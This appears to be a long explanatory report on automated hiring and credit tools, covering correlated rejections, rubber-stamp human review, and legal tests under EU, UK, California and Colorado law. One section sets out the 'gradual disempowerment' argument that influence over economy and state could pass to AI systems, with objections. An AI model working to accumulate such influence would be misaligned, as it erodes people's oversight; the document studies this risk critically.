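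Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them. If every job rejected 41.8% of applicants and each decision were independent, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none, which was also more than the researchers expected by chance. The researchers used each job's actual rejection rate in their own comparison.

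The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but sharing a model wasn't the main reason, because very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The models also shared most of their inputs, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who did badly on the games once could be judged on the same results by other employers during that time.

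The study had no independent measure of ability, so it can't show whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs. Independent interviewers also reject the same people if they agree about who is unqualified. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections across companies were close to independent. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little difference in quality to agree about. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how unusual the vendor's results were.

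In a simulation, the researchers ran 939 people's results through 495 of the vendor's models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. However, under a more realistic pattern of applications, people had to apply for 25 jobs before the chance of failing them all fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much harm this causes overall. With fixed numbers of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Rejection by one employer also needn't mean rejection by all, because an employer that hires its top-ranked applicant takes that person out of the running for the others. The point about numbers is correct under those assumptions, so the question becomes who goes without work and why. The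 point about rejection is weaker when employers use a fixed cutoff, because an applicant who scores 0.45 stays below a cutoff of 0.5 even if everyone above him has found a job.

A vendor's overall figures may also hide what happens at one employer. Across all the jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning level. When the researchers checked each job separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell below the warning level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A manager who relied on the vendor's combined figure would have had no reason to suspect her own vacancy. (Such a gap can prompt an investigation but doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, and whether a vendor shares liability is a separate question.)

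### Could influence pass to the AI systems themselves?

In the cases above, influence mostly moved from one group of people to another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state to AI systems, without any sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. People might still vote, own companies and sign decisions, but those acts would have less and less effect on what happens.

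Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this. A company could replace its managers with such systems because its competitors had done so, and a government could follow for similar reasons. These changes could reinforce one another. For instance, a population with less economic power might find it harder to pass laws protecting its remaining influence.

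*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a series of reasonable decisions could leave people with formal authority but no effective influence. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence, so neither temporary delegation nor dependence is enough. By that standard, an employer that could replace its screening tool next year has not permanently lost control, even if its managers approve everything the tool recommends today.

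Jedlička (2026) makes the most developed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out how people interpret what is happening, organise against it and fight over it. The scenarios therefore depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, such conflict could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction unpredictably. The RealPage case gives him some support, since journalists, renters, prosecutors and lawmakers all responded. But the proposed federal settlement came more than three years after the first major press report, and the renters had a visible price to complain about, whereas an applicant removed by a filter may not know there is anything to resist.

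Others question whether handing over decisions is bad. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that AI systems with the right aims could decide better than selfish or incompetent people and so increase our effective control of events. It also asks whether society could deal with the problems as they emerge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The manager who did better with the strong tool in Aghion and Tirole's model is a small example, though she gained only because the tool's choices usually matched her own.

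The management evidence supports one part of Kulveit and colleagues' claim, that people can hold the right to decide while somebody else largely settles the outcome, and that this can happen through small steps that each seem sensible. It does not directly support the claim that AI systems will end up with the influence. At RealPage, at pymetrics and in the Dutch police, identifiable people chose the data, the limits or the message. For influence to pass to AI systems in the way the paper describes, those people would also have to stop making real choices about objectives and thresholds, and others would have to be unable to step in. The paper is an argument about how this could happen and does not measure its speed or likelihood.

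### Ways to keep control

An employer can start by deciding who may change each threshold. Chief Talent Officer advises asking vendors whether a system ranks or rejects by default, whether the customer can set its authority separately for each kind of decision, and whether it logs every change. Because a log is of little use if nobody reads it, the employer should also name a person who has to approve each change, and show that person how many past applicants it would have moved across the threshold. The analyst who raised the cutoff from 68 to 70 might have hesitated if the software had first shown that the change would put 600 more people a year below the cutoff.

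Some companies configure more of the tool themselves. In IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*, Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the cybersecurity firm Huntress, says her team assigns the weight of each job requirement and reviews both top and low matches. This keeps discretion inside the company, though the recruiting team may hold it instead of the hiring manager. A manager who has to work with the person hired should at least see the weights before the tool applies them.

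A vendor's update can undo this work, because a threshold of 70 means something different once a new model produces the scores. Contracts should require notice before an update and enough time to test it. Park recommends repeating behavioural tests whenever a model changes. For a hiring tool, the employer could keep 500 old applications and score them with both versions. If each version passes 125 people but only 100 pass both, 25 people would lose their place and 25 others would gain one. Someone should read those 50 files before the new version goes live. If the vendor can keep the old version running during the test, the employer can continue recruiting without first accepting the update.

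Testing also gives a customer something specific to ask for. IT Brew reports that the consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing the choices of an AI tool for finding candidates with those of its own staff. The tool left out people whom the staff preferred, and the vendor adjusted it to match the company's standards. West Monroe now runs similar tests twice a year. Because the comparison measured agreement with the staff, the adjustment could have copied their mistakes into the tool. Interviewing some candidates that only the tool had chosen would have made the test more informative. West Monroe's chief people officer says she likes working with smaller vendors because they are still willing to adapt. A small customer of a very large vendor may not have that option.

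An employer whose vendor refuses to change anything needs to be able to leave. It needs its own copies of applications, scores and decisions in a form another system can read, a contract that doesn't make leaving too expensive, and staff who can run a hiring round without the tool for a few weeks. Switching helps only if the replacement behaves differently, and it may not if both vendors build on the same underlying model or train on similar data. Before signing with a new vendor, the employer can run the same 500 applications through both tools and see whether they reject the same people.

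## When the law treats a human signature as a decision

An employer that keeps its screening tool also takes on legal duties, some of which depend on what its managers do before they sign. Lawmakers have written two kinds of test. Under an involvement test, a decision counts as human if the manager took enough part in it. An influence test brings a decision under the law if the tool's output affected the result enough. Careful review can satisfy an involvement test without removing the tool's influence, since a manager may study a file for an hour and still favour the applicant with the higher score.

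Suppose three employers use a tool that gives the same applicant 45 out of 100 and recommends rejecting him. At the first, a manager approves the rejection in four seconds without opening his file. At the second, a manager reads the whole application and decides against him before looking at the score. At the third, the tool removes 450 applicants, including him, and a manager chooses freely from the remaining 150.

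### How much human involvement is enough

The best-known involvement test is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

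Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that word would let a company avoid the article by having an employee click a button. Data protection authorities reject this reading in their joint guidelines, finalised in 2018. They expect more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

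In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a different way to avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

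The court was concerned that if only the lender made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, the agency can count as having made a decision even when a loan officer signs. The test of human involvement now also considers influence, because someone has to judge how strongly the lender relied on the score.

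The court didn't say how strongly a decision must depend on a score for the rule to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. But a loan officer who reads every file might refuse the same people for her own reasons, and it is unclear whether the judgment covers her. The case also involved two separate organisations, one producing the score and the other using it. An employer whose own data team produces the score already holds both the score and the file, so the gap in legal protection is smaller.

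Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that employees in its risk team had reviewed their cases. In 2021, a lower court accepted that these were human decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. In a companion case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions about allocating work.

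In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the cases where companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a contract can make automation necessary even if a person could have made the decision. That could help an employer with many applications, although under the 2018 guidelines automated sifting may already count as necessary when a job attracts tens of thousands. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so a token signature would be no more useful than before.

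The UK changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The Act also loosened the restrictions, so organisations can automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

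California's SB 947, signed on September 30, 2026 and effective July 1, 2027, distinguishes between sole and primary reliance on automated systems. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker or deactivate their account. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human reviewer to investigate independently and compile corroborating or supporting information, which can include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) writes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* that an employer relying primarily on the output must also notify workers and give them access to data.

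Suppose a tool recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for being slow. A manager who signs the dismissal on that basis alone is relying solely on the tool. If she also has one complaint from a colleague, she is probably still relying primarily on it. If a year of poor evaluations would have led her to dismiss him anyway, she may not be relying on it in either way. An earlier version of the bill avoided this question by requiring an investigation whenever an output assisted the decision, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers later narrowed the duty to primary reliance.

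### Colorado's influence test

Colorado decided not to make coverage depend on how much a person took part. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from January 1, 2027 to decisions about such things as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It covers an automated tool that is used to "materially influence" one of these decisions, which requires two things:

1. The output is a factor in making the decision, and more than a "de minimis", or negligible, one.
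2. The output affects the outcome, for example by limiting the options, by scoring, ranking or classifying people, by making a recommendation, or by "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made" in some other way.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. A score that nobody opens doesn't meet the first condition, unless the software has already used it to remove the applicant. The second condition resembles the counterfactual test for material influence, but its last words are looser. Suppose a manager spends twice as long on files with low scores but makes the same decisions she would have made without the tool. The two halves of the sentence then give different answers, because the scores changed how she decided without changing the outcome.

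*Colorado's Updated AI Law* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) notes that the statute has no general exception for outputs that a person reviews. Material influence doesn't make a decision unlawful, but it does require the employer to tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool and to explain the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision. Applicants can also ask for corrections to their data and for "meaningful human review", though the employer only has to provide the review as far as is commercially reasonable. Colorado therefore uses the tool's influence to decide which cases the law covers, and the reviewer's involvement to decide what counts as a proper review.

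The statute's definition of meaningful human review has several parts.

| The reviewer must | In a hiring case |
|---|---|
| Have authority to approve, modify or override the decision | She can put the applicant back in the running |
| Consider relevant, available primary evidence | She reads his application as well as his score |
| Have training for the review | She knows how to assess this kind of applicant |
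| Not default to the output | She would reject a score that the file contradicted |
| Have enough information to understand the output | She knows its intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors |

The last requirement may make the one above it harder to meet. To understand why the tool gave the applicant 45, the reviewer will probably look at the 45 and may then anchor on it. An employer could have her read the application and record her view before she sees the 45, but the statutory definition doesn't specify an order.

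### What Colorado's rules add

The statute lets the state's attorney general write rules on material influence. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the first, a factor would be de minimis only if it was trifling or incidental, even if other factors mattered much more. Under the second, any factor that wasn't "substantial" could be de minimis. An employer could show this by proving that a knowledgeable person with authority had independently analysed other substantial information.

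Both standards included a presumption of material influence. It would apply to an output such as a score, ranking or threshold if

- it concerned the person the decision was about,
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the process, or the tool used it to screen what she saw, and
- it was consistent with the outcome.

The employer could then rebut the presumption. Under the stricter standard, it could show, for example, that the manager recorded an independent judgement before she could see the output, or that she decided on other documented and consistently applied grounds, such as a minimum grade.

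The presumption would cover only some of the shortlist manager's 600 applicants. It would cover the 450 the tool removed, because removal is consistent with rejection. If she hired one of the other 150, it wouldn't cover the remaining 149, because the tool kept them in and she turned them down. They could still argue that the tool had influenced the decision, but they couldn't rely on the presumption. If the tool also ranked the 150, the presumption would cover those near the bottom too.

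The department made its choice in a revised draft on October 6. According to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI* (2026), the new standard was closer to the one in California's privacy regulations but kept a rebuttable presumption. The California regulations, which are separate from SB 947, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's move towards this standard gave human involvement a larger role in its influence test. Both laws start to apply on January 1, 2027, but they still differ in scope, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes their thresholds as "vastly different".

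Colorado's Department of Law adopted its rules on November 19, 2026. In *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) explains that under these rules a tool's output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if it filters, organises or narrows the information she considers, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. The firm's example is a tool that ranks several hundred applicants for a manager who mainly interviews those at the top.

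At the end of November, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The attorney general first has to issue a formal opinion, and the rules become final 20 days after publication (Moore & Van Allen, 2026, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*). The AI company xAI is also challenging the Act in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block it. If that period began on November 19, the deadline is December 17. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The law can therefore take effect on January 1 before anybody can enforce it.

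### The EU AI Act judges the tool

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "materially influencing", but to classify software rather than individual decisions. It lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to the Act's preamble, such a system does not affect the substance of the decision.

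The exemption is available if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document;
- it detects patterns or departures from patterns in earlier decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
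- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating files.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work, and a tool that scores applicants from their CVs almost certainly does this. The file reader's employer therefore almost certainly can't use the second condition to exempt the tool, even if its managers are careful and the file reader finishes her assessment before seeing the score.

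This simplifies the test, because a vendor can classify a scoring tool before selling it, without knowing how each customer's managers will behave. Colorado's test, by contrast, depends on how somebody uses the output. The drawback is that the AI Act puts a tool whose scores managers ignore in the same class as one whose scores they always follow. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026. Guidelines can help vendors with borderline cases, but they can't change the text of the Act, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of it.

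### Three managers under each test

The table applies the tests to the three managers. For SB 947, which covers workers, not applicants, suppose each manager is deciding whom to dismiss and that the tool has picked ten of 200 employees for the shortlist manager to consider.

| Test | Fast signer | File reader | Shortlist manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: solely automated? | Probably yes | Probably no | Probably yes for the 450, no for the 150 |
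| UK: no meaningful human involvement? | Probably yes | Probably no | Probably yes for the 450, no for the 150 |
| California SB 947: sole or primary reliance? | Sole | Probably neither | Unsettled |
| Colorado: material influence? | Yes | Unsettled | Yes for the 450, probably no for the other rejected applicants |
| Colorado: would this pass as meaningful human review? | No | Probably, with training and information about the tool | No for the 450 |
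| EU AI Act: high-risk tool? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fast signer's results are the easiest to predict because she has seen no primary evidence and has no chance in four seconds to find a reason to disagree. The 2018 guidelines require her to consider the relevant data as well as have the authority to refuse, so an employer could not rely on her authority alone.

The outcome for the file reader under Colorado law depends on details that a decision log may not contain. If she signed the rejection before opening the score, the score can't have been a factor. If she formed a view, looked at the score and then signed, the August presumption would have applied if her view and the score agreed. A time-stamped record of her earlier view could have rebutted the presumption. Without that record, her employer would have had only her word that the score changed nothing. If the score changed her mind,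 it materially influenced the decision, however well she had read the file.

For the shortlist manager, the answer depends on the applicant. She made a real decision about each of the 150, but nobody considered the other 450. Her employer could argue that the only decision was whom to hire, and that a person made it. *SCHUFA* weakens this argument because the Court of Justice found a decision in an earlier, automated step. But that case was about a credit score, and the court might not treat every hiring filter the same way.

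The tool selected ten of the 200 employees for scrutiny, and the manager chose which of the ten to dismiss after reading their files. It's hard to say whether she relied primarily on the tool under SB 947. The tool's part would look much larger if she had to dismiss eight of the ten than if she dismissed one.

### Does an influence test catch too much?

Businesses have argued that Colorado's test is too broad. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said that several provisions went beyond the statute and urged the department to narrow the presumption (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The most difficult case at the October 26 hearing was when the output and an independent human review reach the same result. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some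 speakers wanted the rule to depend on actual reliance, while others supported the presumption.

The objection has some force, because a good tool and a good manager will often reach the same result, and a presumption based on agreement will then cover many decisions the tool didn't change. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner observes that an output's influence will be more than negligible in most situations, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

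The consequences of being covered are fairly mild, though. Suppose the employer that fills 20 jobs from 12,000 applications a year is in Colorado. It would owe explanations to up to 11,980 rejected applicants, but software can write most of them. If 2% of those applicants (an invented figure) asked for a human review and each review took half an hour, that would take about 120 hours a year. Employers can also refuse reviews that aren't commercially reasonable, but they have to support a refusal with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

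A larger problem may be that the notices stop being informative. If every employer sends one, an applicant can't tell from receiving it whether a tool decided his case or merely confirmed what a manager thought. He would have to learn that from the notice's description of the tool's role. In one example from the August draft, an employer tells a candidate that it gave the tool's score the same weight as the interviewers' scores, so he can estimate how much the tool's score mattered.

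The test also misses some influential tools. The statute excludes those that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. Suppose a language model writes a five-line summary of each application, and one summary mentions the applicant's career gap but omits a prize. A manager who reads only the summaries may well reject that applicant, even though the software produced no score or recommendation. The employer would say the tool only summarised. The applicant could reply that, according to Barnes & Thornburg, the adopted rules cover outputs that narrow the information a manager considers. The line between organising a file and narrowing it could be hard to draw.

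Whole sectors are also exempt from most of the Act. Its main duties don't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except in their role as employers. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as compliant. The department has stated that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, as Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports. The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover a doctor who rejects an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds, or a public job-centre clerk who accepts 99% of a tool's results.

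### Staged review

An involvement test gives a company a reason to add a person to the process, and this costs least if the person signs quickly. Reviewing 12,000 applications takes about 33 hours at ten seconds each and 1,000 hours at five minutes each. If either was enough to exempt the decisions from the law, few companies would pay for the extra 967 hours. The test's effect therefore depends on whether a court or regulator can tell a quick signature from a real review, as the appeal court did with Uber.

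SB 947 makes a signature alone less useful to a company, because a company that stops relying solely on a tool may still rely on it primarily and have to investigate. But reviewers could treat the duty to compile "corroborating or supporting information" as a search for reasons to agree with the tool. Suppose each of the five sources named in the bill analysis independently has a 30% chance of containing something unflattering about a good worker. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a reviewer who stops at the first piece of support will usually be able to corroborate a mistaken output.

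The sources may not be independent of the tool either. If a supervisor wrote a poor evaluation after seeing the worker's low productivity score, the evaluation repeats the score. The earlier version of SB 947 also barred employers from using an output that the reviewer found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Such a rule works only if the reviewer looks for evidence against the output as well as for it.

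Under the presumption in Colorado's August draft, a rating that a manager recorded before seeing the score was a legal defence as well as a remedy for anchoring. This could tempt employers to collect ratings that managers entered without thinking, since even those could help the employer's defence. A regulator should check that such ratings vary between applicants and bear some relation to the files before accepting them.

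Another passage in the August draft might have rewarded reviews done only for show. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) treated a full reversal as an indication that a review had been meaningful. A reviewer who read nothing and reversed one case in 20 at random would have 20 such indications after 400 reviews, while a careful reviewer whose tool was always right would have none. At the hearing, speakers disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome. Judging its quality makes more sense, although quality is harder to measure.

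The same draft contained better safeguards. Where feasible, the reviewer couldn't be the original decision-maker or one of that person's subordinates. Managers couldn't steer the reviewer or punish her for disagreeing, and she couldn't use automated tools to help her. However, the draft also allowed her to review the tool instead of the person. In its example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the customer's score was below the threshold. This would catch a malfunction but not a badly set threshold.

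### Proving that a reviewer defaulted to the output

Colorado's definition excludes a reviewer who "defaults" to the output, but a regulator can't see her reasoning. A long run of approvals doesn't establish whether she defaulted, but the regulator can look for evidence of conditions that lead reviewers to do so, such as missing files, pressure to agree and too little time.

The August draft would have required companies to keep much of the necessary evidence. For each review, they would have had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the primary evidence available to her, whether she approved, changed or overrode the output, and a written justification. The reasons given to the consumer would have had to refer to the evidence in the case instead of repeating the tool's general logic. The statute requires only records "reasonably necessary" to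 demonstrate compliance, kept for at least three years, and gives version identifiers and change logs as examples.

Review times are most useful when they are extreme. A reviewer can't read a ten-page application in four seconds, but having it open for six minutes doesn't prove that she read it, because she could have been doing something else. A regulator could also check the order of events. If the log shows that she opened the score, wrote her reasons and only then opened the application, her reasons can't have come from the application.

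Past errors by the tool offer stronger evidence, and nobody has to plant them. Suppose a vendor discovers that a fault took 20 points off the scores of 60 applicants, and the reviewer had upheld 57 of their rejections. Most of them may have deserved rejection anyway, so the regulator could have two people read the 60 applications without scores. If both would have reinstated the same 30 applicants, the reviewer had corrected at most three of those mistakes. Her employer would then have to explain what she saw in the other 27 or more applications that two independent readers missed.

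An update to the model can also serve as a test. If a vendor's new version starts giving lower scores to people with career breaks, and the reviewer starts upholding more rejections of those applicants the same week, she was probably following the scores. The comparison requires similar applicants before and after the update, and no other change in the job or the instructions. If the company keeps change logs, as the statute suggests, the regulator can find the date of the update there.

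The burden of proof may matter as much as the evidence. Uber lost partly because it couldn't show from its records that its reviewers were qualified. Colorado's presumption puts a similar burden on companies over material influence, but not over whether a completed review was genuine. On that second question, the attorney general would probably have to show a pattern. A pattern would also help him act faster. Until 2030, he normally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, but he can skip this step if the company acted knowingly or repeatedly.

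Nobody else can enforce these duties, since the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. The department has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise Crenshaw criticised as too vague for businesses to rely on. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave it $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 830 hours a year. If the employee spent all those hours reading applications, at half an hour each, they would get through about 1,660, or 14% of the number received by the one employer with 20 vacancies.

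## Who answers when the signer did not really decide

Even if a regulator proves that a reviewer deferred to a tool, somebody still has to tell the rejected applicant what went wrong and what he can do about it. Everyone involved can say someone else was responsible. The manager had four seconds and a score, the analyst who set the threshold never saw the application, and the vendor leaves hiring decisions to its customers.

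Put together, these excuses seem to show that no one is answerable:

1. A person answers for an outcome only if their own judgement could have changed it.
2. The signer lacked the time, evidence or standing to change it.
3. So the signer does not answer for it.
4. The model controller did not decide this case.
5. So no one answers for it.

The last step wouldn't follow even if the first four were true, because the list leaves out the employer. "Answering" for an outcome can mean explaining it, putting it right or taking the blame. An employer can owe an applicant a second look at his file even when nobody in the company deserves blame, so an excuse that removes blame may not remove the duty to explain the outcome or put it right.

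### Signing without reading

The manager who approved a rejection in four seconds still chose to sign without reading. By signing, she also told the applicant that somebody had assessed him. She can be held responsible for that false assurance even if a careful reader would have rejected him too.

A manager's best defence is that refusing would have achieved nothing, because her boss would have passed the file to a colleague who would sign. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose the boss was ready to reverse any refusal, but the manager signed without thinking. She couldn't have changed the outcome, but she can still be responsible because the boss's plan had no effect on what she did. Her defence would also excuse too many people. If each of ten managers would have signed in place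 of any other, none could have changed the outcome alone, so all ten would be excused, and a company could get rid of responsibility by hiring more signers.

The first premise is therefore too strict, at least for blame. The defence is much stronger for a manager who tried to refuse and was overruled.

A signer's control is a matter of degree, not all or nothing as the second premise implies, and she can ask for more of it. A manager with too many files can request a smaller caseload, send back a file with missing evidence, or tell her superiors in writing that she isn't really reviewing the cases. If they turn her down, they can no longer claim they thought she was reviewing them properly.

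However, some people can't safely make such demands. A clerk on a three-month contract may lose her job for complaining, while a medical director who signs insurance denials probably has more savings and other job offers. A demand that fails also leaves the signer with no more control than before. The second premise may therefore hold for the clerk but not the director, so an investigator has to check it for each signer.

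### The pilots of Flight 447

Signers can also get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

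One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and the computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The standard way to recover from a stall was to point the nose down.

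The design made this harder to work out. The two pilots at the controls gave opposite commands, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

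French investigators listed several causes, including the tubes, the feedback from the system, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that Airbus had begun replacing the tubes on this model but hadn't yet reached this plane. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for what to do when the automation disengaged.

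French judges have since disagreed about who should answer for the crash. In 2023 a court found that Air France and Airbus had made mistakes, but acquitted them of manslaughter because it did not find that the mistakes had caused the crash. It did acknowledge civil liability (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). On May 21, 2026, an appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, 2026, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, so the conviction isn't final.

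Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, so the conviction doesn't refute her. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

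Hiring mistakes usually come to light slowly, if at all. In this respect they are more like the Therac-25 overdoses than the crash of Flight 447. A manager may be more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, after a single shocking decision than after years of wrongly rejected applicants.

### Liable, but not in control

Legal liability can fall on the wrong person too. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is police officers who search air passengers after an algorithm has analysed booking records and social media. Officers can in theory ignore the algorithm's suggestions, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow every lead, partly because the police use the results of searches to test and adjust the system.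 The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable for its errors.

His evidence that officers always follow the leads is thin, since it comes largely from conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an EU border agency figure that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, but that figure is for ordinary border checks, not for reviewing an algorithm's output.

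Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Six are that the operator has little time, few qualifications, poor support, incomplete information or no real authority to disagree, or has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round. The seventh is heavy personal liability, because a company may have put the person there mainly to take the blame. Liability is unreliable as a sign by itself, since a surgeon bears heavy liability and also has a great deal of control. It means more when the liable person has 12 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence.

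Wagner wants people to be more liable the more control they have. His model is EU aviation rules, under which a front-line worker isn't punished for a mistake in keeping with her training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence. A similar rule would protect a manager who misses an error in a ten-second review that her employer designed, but might not protect one who falsely records that she has read 400 files.

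He also thinks that people and technical systems should share responsibility. But a scoring tool can't apologise or pay compensation, and Elish notes that holding non-humans to account doesn't serve justice the way holding people to account does. The tool's share of responsibility has to go to the people and companies that built it, configured it and chose to use it.

### Deciding a class of cases

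An analyst who raises a threshold from 68 to 70 decides the cases of the 600 people a year who will drop below it, all together, even though he doesn't know their names or consider any case individually. He could have estimated the consequences. If a test had shown that about 30 of the 600 would have been good hires (an invented figure), he accepted about 30 mistaken rejections when he made the change.

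The analyst can reply that every general rule makes some mistakes. A legislator who sets the driving age at 17 doesn't wrong careful 16-year-olds, and people judge the rule by whether it is reasonable overall. If recruiters had no time to read more files, 70 may have been a sensible threshold.

That is a good defence against blame, and it limits what the analyst has to answer for. He should be able to explain why he chose 70, what errors he expected and whether he checked for them afterwards. He needn't explain why a particular applicant scored 69. If the threshold was reasonable, that applicant may have lost his chance without anyone doing wrong, but the company can still look at his file when he complains. So the fourth premise is true only in a narrow sense, and it doesn't remove the duties to explain and to correct.

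A court can hold a company liable without identifying the person whose judgement determined the decision. Employers are commonly liable for what their staff do at work, and a claim for disparate impact, where a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, doesn't require that anyone intended the disadvantage.

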